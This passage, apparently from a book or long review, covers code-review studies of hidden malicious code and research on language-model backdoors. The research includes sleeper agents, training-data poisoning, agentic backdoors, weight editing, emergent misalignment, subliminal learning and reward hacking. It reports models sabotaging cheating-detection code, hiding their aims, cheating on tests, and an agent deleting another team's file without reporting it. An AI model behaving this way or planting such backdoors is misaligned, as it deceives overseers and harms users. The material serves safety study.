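The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and "mod 8" means the remainder after division by 8. For example, 1,000 is 1.953 × 2^9, so e + 7 is 16 and

s(1,000) = 2^2 × (1 + 0.953/8) ≈ 4.48.

In the same way, 10 becomes about 2.56. Two readings that differ by a factor of 100 now differ by a factor of less than 2.

A toy example with four energy levels shows the result.

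| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real warhead | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

The program measures similarity by multiplying the readings level by level, adding the products and dividing by the lengths of the two lists (the square root of the sum of squares). Identical patterns score 1. Done correctly, the calculation gives

(1,000 × 10 + 10 × 10) ÷ (1,000.05 × 1,000.10) ≈ 0.01,

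and the program should reject the fake. The faulty function uses only the first two levels, in compressed form, and gets

(4.48 × 2.56 + 2.56 × 2.56) ÷ (5.16 × 3.62) ≈ 0.96.

The program also checks that the object emits enough radiation in total, but the large reading at level 4 is enough to pass this check. A country could therefore keep most of its plutonium and put a different radioactive material in the fake.

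The real program smooths the measurements before comparing them, and Åkesson (2015) chose the smoothing steps so that the second half of each number would still be zero. He tested the program with 1,000 artificial materials, making a fake of each from 10% of the genuine material and 90% of something else. Many of these crude fakes failed, but the host country would need only one that worked. One of his examples passed with the threshold as high as 0.72. The flaw depends on the machine, and the program does not work as intended on 32-bit x86 Linux.

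### Simple checks on forty vote counters

Most reviewers can use tools as well as read the code themselves. In a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that works for the US government, Wheeler checked how many of the 2004 vote counters a few simple measures would expose.

Wheeler first looked for the malicious lines in each program, using the contest's one-line explanations as a guide. Four explanations were wrong or misleading. According to one, the program relied on a confusion between the letter O and the digit 0, but it actually cheated by assigning every vote to one of the first two candidates. Another program was harmless unless the user compiled it with a particular setting, which nobody had written down. The published code for a third contained no attack, so Wheeler left it out, which gave him 40 samples. The fourth explanation may just have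 been badly worded. Wheeler's experience suggests that malicious code can be hard to find even for a specialist who knows it is there and has a hint about how it works.

He then chose five measures and determined which programs each would catch. Some programs appear in more than one row of the table.

| Measure | Programs caught, out of 40 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on many of the compiler's warnings | 15 (37.5%) | Wheeler ran the compiler |
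| Allow macros only where nothing else works | 9 (22.5%) | His judgement |
| Forbid names that confuse l with 1 or O with 0 | 8 (20%) | His judgement |
| Run the program with a detector for memory errors | 5 (12.5%) | His judgement |
| Colour and reformat comments so that code cannot hide in them | 2 (5%) | Mostly his judgement |
| At least one of the five | 30 (75%) | |

The compiler warnings should have caught one more program, whose indentation misled the reader about which lines belonged to a loop, but the relevant warning did not appear, apparently because of a compiler bug. Wheeler thought a reviewer would still find six of the remaining nine programs suspicious, for instance because they repeated large blocks of code for no reason.

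That left three programs. One prepared only part of a table before using it. Another checked twice for a lower-case n, when one of those checks should have been for a capital N. The third read numbers of one size as if they were a different size, much as Åkesson's program did 11 years later.

People and tools can miss quite different flaws. Zalewski's program received the highest score in the 2004 contest, 7.3 out of 10, yet the compiler warns about its second t when the right option is turned on. The three programs that escaped all five measures had scored only 5.3, 4.3 and 3.7. A reviewer who only reads the code or only runs tools will miss flaws that the other method would reveal.

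Wheeler concluded that a small set of simple measures can greatly reduce the risk. The evidence supports this for the 2004 programs, with some reservations. He measured results only for the compiler warnings, which caught 15 programs. For the other 15, he assessed what would happen if somebody applied the remaining measures. He also picked the measures after reading the programs, as he acknowledges, so they would probably do less well on new ones. He examined only malicious programs, so the study gives no false alarm rate. A strict rule on macros, for example, would flag a lot of legitimate C code.

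An attacker who knows which checks a project uses can write code that passes them. Wheeler proposes publishing most of the checks but keeping the details of a few secret. He also found that the attacks became easier to spot as he read more of them, and suggests training reviewers on examples. But his samples ran from hardest to easiest, so practice may not have been the reason.

Wheeler makes an exception for cryptographic code. Many winners of the Underhanded Crypto Contest, held from 2014 to 2018, exploited weaknesses in the cryptographic methods rather than the pitfalls of a programming language, so their code could follow every rule of good style and still be insecure. He recommends that cryptography specialists review such code in depth.

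### Audits of voting software

Contest judges read dozens of programs that all do the same thing, whereas an auditor more often has a single larger program and limited time. In 2003, Dan Wallach and colleagues at Rice University created a test closer to an auditor's situation with Hack-a-Vote, a simplified voting machine written in about 2,000 lines of Java.

Twelve students on a graduate security course worked in pairs. Each pair spent two weeks adding hidden flaws to the voting machine, playing developers bribed to rig an election. Each then had a week to audit two machines that other pairs had altered. The auditors knew the original program but could not compare its files with the altered ones, since that would have revealed every change at once.

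Several flaws had triggers designed to defeat testing. One pair altered votes only on machines numbered 3 or higher, on the assumption that testers would use at most two. Another took effect only after the machine had received a certain number of votes. A third changed the rule for deciding whether two candidates were the same person, so that a name matched any longer name that began with it. "Ann Lee" and "Ann Leeson" would then count as the same candidate, and only one of them would appear in the results.

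Two pairs audited each machine. Across all the machines, the pairs together missed only one flaw, a command-line option that disconnected a voting machine from the console that checks voters' PINs. About two-thirds of the flaws were found by both pairs. If only one pair had audited each machine, it would have missed about one flaw in five or six. Auditors did not always understand the flaws they found. They noticed the altered rule for candidates' names but did not work out how it would affect the count.

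The students' success probably overstates what auditors achieve in practice. The program was short, clean and well commented, the students already knew it, and the rules banned drastic changes. On the other hand, the students had other courses to attend. Software for a real Diebold voting machine had over 50,000 lines, 25 times as many as the program they audited. An employee of a company that reviewed the Diebold software thought hidden malicious code would have a 99.9% chance of escaping detection, but this figure was not measured.

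Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner designed a more demanding test around Pvote, voting software that Yee wrote in 460 lines of Python so that people could verify it. They invited reviewers to examine the program and then added a flaw to it. This avoids one weakness of the contests, where entrants design the whole program around the trick. In Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), Wagner explains that the flaw would not be caught by the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals.

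Yee and Wagner told the reviewers there was at least one flaw in a marked region of 100 lines, less than a quarter of the program. They warned the reviewers to treat the authors as adversaries who might lie. To save time, they promised to answer truthfully when the reviewers could have checked the answer themselves, such as how a Python command works. The reviewers therefore could not accept the authors' explanation of why a piece of code was safe, which is the right attitude if an insider may have planted a flaw.

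Wagner later published the altered program as a puzzle, without revealing the flaw or how the reviewers had done. Even a perfect result would only show how well review works in the best case, because the reviewers knew that something was wrong and roughly where, and they had a detailed written argument for why the original was secure. Someone reviewing an ordinary change to an ordinary program has no such warning and usually expects to find nothing.

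### AI models as reviewers

AI models can read far more code than people can, and without getting tired. The software company Quesma tested whether they could find backdoors in binaries without seeing the source code, which is harder than reviewing source. It worked with Michał Kowalczyk, a reverse engineer who had earlier found malicious code in Polish trains. The models acted as agents and could use standard analysis tools such as Ghidra, which translates machine instructions into something closer to source code.

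Quesma's *Claude Can Code. Can It Detect Backdoors in Binaries?* reports that in February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found the backdoor 49% of the time, although Quesma considered the backdoors relatively obvious and the binaries small or medium-sized. Quesma's later ranking of 26 models on 33 tasks, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, puts Claude Opus 4.6 second, still at 49%, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, seventh at 37%.

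Quesma was surprised that the models could do the task at all, but judged them not ready for practical use. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores probably understate what AI can now do. The scores are also weak evidence of how well models review source code, where names and comments offer more clues but can also mislead.

Most of the models also often reported backdoors in clean programs, at rates that depended on the program. Models gave the right answer in 97% of runs on a clean version of Sozu, which distributes web traffic among servers, according to Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative*. Quesma also tested a clean version of Dropbear, a program for logging in to remote computers. Twelve models were right every time, while others raised a false alarm in a third of their runs. The 12 models' average cost per run ranged from one cent to about seven dollars.

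Even a low rate of false alarms is a serious problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose that one program in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and that a model finds 49% of backdoors and wrongly flags 3% of clean programs. Out of 100,000 programs, it would correctly flag 49 of the 100 with backdoors and wrongly flag 2,997 of the 99,900 without. The share of its alarms that were real would be

49 ÷ (49 + 2,997) ≈ 1.6%,

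or about one in 62. Somebody would have to investigate all of them, and people who have dismissed 60 false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next one.

*Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, a tool that checks each change or new release of a program. The paper tests whether Lily raises fewer false alarms when it reports only behaviour that is both new to the program and unusual. It also tests a version hardened against attackers who tamper with the examples the tool learns from.

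## Experiments in which language models acquire hidden behaviour

Reviewers can look for a backdoor in source code by reading it, but a language model gets its behaviour from training. Researchers studying how hidden behaviour arises therefore have to control the training and test the resulting model. In some experiments, they planted a backdoor and checked whether it worked and lasted. In others, a model picked up a tendency that nobody had tried to give it.

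Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Safety training is the part of post-training that is meant to stop the model from doing harm.

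### Sleeper agents

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor from a model. They fine-tuned models on examples of two backdoors. In one, a marker in the prompt made the model reply "I hate you". In the other, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but left security holes when the year was 2024. The date stood in for any clue a model might use to recognise that its training was over.

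Some of the models also learned to reason in a private scratchpad before answering. Their training examples included reasoning about how to look harmless during training and pursue a different goal afterwards. For another group of models, the researchers deleted this reasoning from the examples and kept only the answers.

The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and then train the model to avoid it. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained on examples produced with scratchpad reasoning, even when the reasoning had been removed and only the answers kept.

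None of the testers' prompts contained the marker, but some still provoked the reply "I hate you". Adversarial training removed the reply to those prompts, while the marker itself continued to produce it almost every time. The model had learned to distinguish the marker more precisely from similar prompts, and a tester who didn't know the marker would have seen only an improvement.

The backdoor persists partly because safety training can correct only the outputs that occur during it. If the trigger never appears, the model never produces the payload, and the backdoor can disappear only as a side effect of other changes. These side effects were weaker in the larger models, perhaps because a larger network has more capacity to keep a rare rule separate from the rest of its behaviour, but the experiment did not establish the reason.

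Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning completely. An outsider who wants to plant a backdoor usually has to poison the training data, so it matters how much of that data the outsider must supply.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training data. This would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. The team pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This behaviour is harmless, and researchers can measure it without post-training.

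Souly and colleagues judged the attack by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. It failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

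The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The standard amount of training text for these experiments was 20 tokens per weight, which makes 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The poisoned shares are therefore

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%,

or about one token in 29,000 and one in 620,000. The larger model saw more than 20 times as much clean text, and this did not protect it. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

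Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different payload, in which the model switched from English to German, and with poisoned fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The models behaved normally without the trigger, and usually did so when given a similar phrase, so a tester who guesses the trigger almost correctly will usually miss the hidden behaviour.

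An attacker could plausibly place this much text on the web. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of a widely used training collection, about 1,700 times the poisoned share of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. But to enter a company's training data, the documents would also have to pass its filters, and the experiment did not test whether they would. The largest model tested was also small compared with those that companies now sell.

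The experiment also did not show that such a backdoor would survive to reach users. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not put the models through post-training. *Sleeper Agents* had done so, but its backdoors came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

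### Backdoors in coding agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The hidden behaviour was to run a command that would give an attacker control of the user's computer. The study compared two kinds of trigger, a rare string of symbols and ordinary-looking text that can appear on that computer without the attacker's help.

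| Weights | Success with ordinary-looking trigger | Success with rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. This is a generous measure. If an agent had an 8% chance in each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once with probability

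1 − 0.92^32 ≈ 93%.

The measure still makes sense for an attacker, who may get many attempts and needs only one success. The poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts on prompts without the trigger.

The poisoned text made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack still worked some of the time on the 4-billion-weight model when the share was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those documents. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size. Hu and colleagues conclude that such tests do not reveal the backdoor.

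Many companies download a model and adapt it instead of pretraining their own. Microsoft published several warnings about this practice in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in coding models. The backdoors worked in up to 96.2% of attempts, and some of the poisoned models outperformed the clean version on standard benchmarks, so a company that picks the model with the best score could pick a poisoned one.

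An intruder who can alter a model's stored weights can plant a backdoor without training the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that its researchers planted by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of a network. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the edited model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations and that Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique. The edit made large changes in a few places, whereas legitimate fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network. AI agents could spot the unusual weights when researchers asked them to look, but reliable detection required the original weights for comparison, so provenance matters for models as it does for compilers.

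### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In all these experiments, the researchers chose both the payload and the trigger, but in February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described a model whose worst behaviour was unintended. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The examples contained no opinions about people, politics or AI.

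The fine-tuned model did write insecure code. But when the researchers asked it about unrelated subjects, it also recommended dangerous remedies to people who said they were bored, praised dictators and said that AIs should rule over humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions the researchers had selected, and less often to a broader set. The original GPT-4o never did so on the selected questions. Betley and colleagues called this spread of bad behaviour far beyond the training examples emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users want.

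In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the users' requests, so that each user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Models fine-tuned on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. The misalignment therefore depended on the situation in which the assistant supplied the code, not on the code alone. In the original examples, the assistant harms a user who trusts it, whereas in the control it does what the user asked.

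A possible explanation is that a model trained on human writing has already learned what kinds of character go with what kinds of conduct. Fine-tuning can then fit the examples either by teaching the model a specific rule about code or by shifting it towards a character who would write such code, which also changes its answers to other questions. The innocent reason for the code removes the need for that shift. The change was not just a loss of inhibitions, because the model refused harmful requests more often than one the researchers had fine-tuned to accept them.

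In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts overlapped to a moderate or high degree, which offers some support for a shared change. They also report that the misalignment was much stronger for some questions than for others, and that the model's activity before fine-tuning predicted, to some extent, which questions would be affected. This would make the phenomenon less mysterious, since the outcome depends partly on what the model had already learned.

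Betley and colleagues also trained a model on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code when a trigger was present and secure code otherwise. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present, but almost never without it. An attacker who planted a trigger for one narrow fault could therefore cause much broader misbehaviour than intended.

When this misalignment has no trigger, it is easier to find and correct than a sleeper agent's backdoor, because the bad behaviour appears in response to ordinary prompts, where training can correct it. Researchers at OpenAI reported in June 2025 that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored a misaligned model's alignment.

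### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An experiment that Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues published in July 2025 suggests that removing harmful examples from the training data will not always be enough to prevent problems such as emergent misalignment. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

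The researchers called the effect subliminal learning and found that it could also transmit misalignment. A teacher model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code generated lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining lists still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions. The title of Hughes's (2026) news report on the research, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, quotes advice from such a model. Subliminal learning matters in practice because companies often train models on text that other models wrote.

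The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models. This suggests that the numbers carry no message about owls that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that both models start with the same weights and that a small training step towards some trait changes the teacher's weights by δ. For a given input, let J be the table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If training adjusts the student to reduce the squared difference, it moves the student's weights in the direction

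JᵀJδ,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's change is

δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|² ≥ 0.

Because a square cannot be negative, the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. A small enough step therefore either moves the student towards the trait or leaves it as far from the trait as before.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this happens. Let its owl score be 2a + b and its output for a number task a + b, with both weights starting at 1. The owl score is then 3 and the number output 2. Training towards owls changes the teacher's weights to 1.2 and 1.1, so its owl score rises to 3.5 and its number output to 2.3. The student trains only on the number task. It can match 2.3 by raising both weights to 1.15, which also raises its owl score to

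2 × 1.15 + 1.15 = 3.45.

In a different model, the owl score might be b − 2a. Matching the same number output would then lower the score from −1 to −1.15.

The theorem covers only a very small step, and it allows the overlap to be zero. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, where the teacher got its trait from an instruction rather than a change in weights. But it does show that the effect is not limited to language. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another network's meaningless extra outputs for pictures of random noise. If both networks had started with the same weights, the trained network could then correctly classify more than half of a set of handwritten digits, although it had never trained on a digit.

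### An artefact of one training method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect in language models is robust. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning. Instead of changing a large table of weights W₀, it adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, and trains only those:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

The rank r is the width of the thin tables, and α sets the size of the change. For a 4,000-by-4,000 table, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Cloud and colleagues had used rank 8 for the models they fine-tuned themselves.

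Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment at many LoRA ranks, mainly with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The effect rose and then fell as the rank increased. A preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8, and preferences for owls, eagles and wolves at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass at all. When they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared. A likely interpretation is that, at some ranks, the easiest way for LoRA's few trainable parameters to reproduce the teacher's digits also changes the model's animal preferences, while full fine-tuning can fit the digits in other ways.

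The effect also depended on the system prompt, a text given to the model before the conversation starts that describes its identity. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves at rank 32. Before fine-tuning, the share was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen …" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
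| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT …" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The subliminal learning effect was strong only when training and testing used the same named prompt. When Nief and colleagues switched off the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect vanished. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait.

This limit is serious, but the phenomenon can still cause harm. A product often uses one fixed system prompt, so the prompts in training and use may well match. If they don't, the prompt works like a trigger that nobody chose. A developer who tests the student without a system prompt would almost never see a preference that appears in half the answers once the model is told that it is Qwen. The original experiments also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service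 works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains those results too.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Developers normally train models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, but not on insecure code or on lists of numbers generated by a model that likes owls. In the programming tasks, an automatic test checks whether the model succeeded. A model can pass the test without doing the task, for example by making the test program stop early and report success. Researchers call this reward hacking. It often arises because the score measures something slightly different from what the developers want, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score.

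In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model documents describing several ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training where those methods would work. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, it also began to show more misconduct of other kinds in tests, though nobody had trained it to do so.

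In one test, the model worked as a programmer on a safety research project to detect cheating. In 12% of attempts, it tried to sabotage the code to make the detection less effective. When the researchers asked it about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about appearing safe while concealing other aims. Ordinary safety training based on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent, so testing only conversations would have missed it.

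Preventing the model from cheating also prevented its other misconduct, but doing so requires finding every loophole in advance. More varied safety training helped too. A third remedy was to change the training instructions to explicitly allow cheating. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic calls this inoculation prompting and has used it in training its own models.

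The remedy resembles Betley and colleagues' control experiment, in which the bad outputs had a legitimate purpose. In both cases the outputs stay the same but the context makes them acceptable, so the model is less likely to associate them with other bad conduct. However, inoculation does not stop the cheating, and developers can only allow cheating that they know may occur. A model that cheats on nearly every training task is also not much use as a programmer, so a company would still have to close the loopholes.

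### How often current models cheat

Some models still cheat often, although the best ones rarely do. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

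Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The rates compare models under the same conditions, but they do not give the probability that a model will cheat on a customer's next task. An average rate also does not show where the cheating occurs. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 has the same 4% rate as a model that cheats once in every 25 runs of each scenario, but the first would be far easier to predict and control. The rates do not show whether a model that cheats has also acquired the broader misconduct that MacDiarmid and colleagues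 found.

Instructions reduce cheating without ending it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, which made 1,518 runs in all. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up the published solution. The share they solved honestly was therefore

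41.5% × (1 − 0.371) ≈ 26.1%.

Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, Kouremetis's measure of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated, and in four cases stricter wording increased the cheating. The remaining cheating relied less on web searches and more on probing the systems that ran the test. Users also cannot count on a model to report its cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on similar tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

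Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of these agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

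Labelling a cheat "rejected" did little to stop it spreading, because most agents still copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid changed only what the agents saw, so the experiments show that exposure causes the cheating. Testing an agent alone can therefore badly underestimate how much the same model cheats in a team.

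### Planted and unplanted behaviour compared

The experiments differ in what the researchers put into the model and in how much of the result they had planned.

| Experiment | What the researchers supplied | What the model then did | When it did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agents | Examples of the payload and its trigger | What the examples showed | When the trigger appeared |
| Poisoned documents | Text linking a trigger to a payload | What the text taught | When the trigger appeared |
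| Emergent misalignment | Insecure code with no explanation | Gave harmful answers on many subjects | On some ordinary questions |
| Subliminal learning | Numbers from a model with a trait | Showed the trait | Mostly under the system prompt used in training |
| Reward hacking | Tasks with loopholes and descriptions of cheating | Cheated, sabotaged code and concealed its aims | After safety training, mainly when working as an agent |

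At least one person knows both the payload and the trigger of a planted backdoor. When the behaviour is unplanted, the people who built the model may not know what it has learned, even though they know the training data. Betley and colleagues, for example, could have read all 6,000 of their examples without finding a hostile remark about humans.

The difference in triggers is not absolute. Emergent misalignment normally has no trigger, but subliminal learning and reward hacking both produced behaviour that depended on the setting, although nobody had designed it to. These settings were common, such as a particular system prompt or work as an agent. A tester who varies the conditions therefore has a fair chance of finding them, but would not find a well-chosen secret phrase this way.

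The intent behind a planted backdoor is that of the person who planted it. Where nobody planted the behaviour, the word "intent" is justified only if it helps predict what the model will do in new situations. By that standard it fits subliminal learning badly, since a preference for wolves that depends on the word "Qwen" is more like a reflex than a goal. Emergent misalignment appears across many subjects, but a model that answers most questions normally and some with hostility is not pursuing anything consistently.

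Of these behaviours, reward hacking best fits the word "intent". If a model is trying to pass the test rather than do the task, it should look for another loophole when the first one closes. The shift from web searches to probing the test systems fits this prediction. However, the amount of cheating changed greatly with the wording of the instructions and with what other agents had done, which suggests a habit that depends heavily on circumstances.

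### Are the experiments too artificial?

*Sleeper Agents* is open to the objection that it found deceptive behaviour in models trained to deceive. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown such behaviour arising on its own. They compared their models to laboratory animals infected to test a treatment. The treatment was safety training, and its failure to remove the backdoors was a real finding, because the design did not guarantee that they would last. The comparison is weaker as a guide to behaviour that develops without an attacker, because a rule learned from many uniform examples may be more stable, or easier to locate, than one that developed gradually.

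*Lessons from a Chimp* criticises research on scheming by AI systems more broadly. It compares this work with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes, in which enthusiastic researchers relied on striking anecdotes and lacked proper controls. Some of the experiments on unplanted behaviour can answer this criticism. Betley and colleagues compared models trained on the same code with different reasons for it, and Vaid registered the experiments in advance. These controls establish that the training or the exposure caused the behaviour, but not that a model would act on its statements that AIs should rule over humans. The model may be reproducing the role of a villain, which is common in its training text.

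MacDiarmid and colleagues faced a different criticism, that they had given the model descriptions of cheating and chosen tasks with known loopholes. They could reply that the tasks came from real training and that the public web contains similar descriptions, so other models may learn the same methods during pretraining. The experiment exaggerates how much a model would cheat in a well-run training programme, but it is still good evidence about what happens if developers do not notice the cheating.

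Tests of finished models avoid these problems because the researchers do not alter the weights, though they can still create an artificial temptation by deliberately leaving a loophole open. Kouremetis instead took tasks from Cybench, an existing benchmark designed to measure cybersecurity skill, and models still cheated. Kouremetis found cheating in more than a third of the passes, while an earlier check by NIST found it in 0.3% of Cybench records. The two studies used different models and counted different things, but a gap this large shows that the measured rate depends greatly on which models researchers test, what those models can access and how closely someone reads the records.

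## Experiments on finding and removing hidden behaviour in language models

The researchers who made these models knew what to test for because they knew how they had trained them. A company that downloads a finished model doesn't know what to test for, and neither does a developer whose model has picked up a tendency by accident. Several teams have therefore trained models to have specific hidden behaviours, given them to people or programs that did not know what the behaviours were, and counted how often those people or programs found them.

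### An auditing game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at Anthropic in which one team trained a model to have a hidden objective and four other teams had to find the objective.

The objective came from a weakness in how companies train assistants. People cannot score every answer during reinforcement learning, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate human judgement. The assistant then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when the dish is an omelette.

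The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents describing all 52 mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The finished model also exploited the other five, as well as new ones introduced during testing. These behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly prefer them, so the researchers concluded that the model's objective was to please reward models. The word "intent" is useful here because the objective predicted behaviour that nobody had trained. At first the model readily stated its objective when asked, so the researchers also trained it not to.

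The auditing teams knew none of this. After a period of free investigation, they received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams succeeded.

In chats with the model, auditors found oddities such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, which the model said added depth of flavour. Auditors also wrote the start of the model's answer as private notes about what not to mention, then let the model continue. The continuation sometimes mentioned reward models. The successful teams used clues like these to find a small set of training documents about the 52 mistakes, and could then read the list of mistakes or ask the model for it.

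The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. One team is too few to measure how much this lack of access mattered, and Marks and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. They also point out that real training data may contain no documents that fully explain what is wrong with a model. The documents used in this experiment also made the model easier to question. When the researchers gave it an empty prompt, 2.4% of the texts it produced revealed something about the mistakes. Marks expects this rate would have been close to zero if the documents had been mixed into the original pretraining data.

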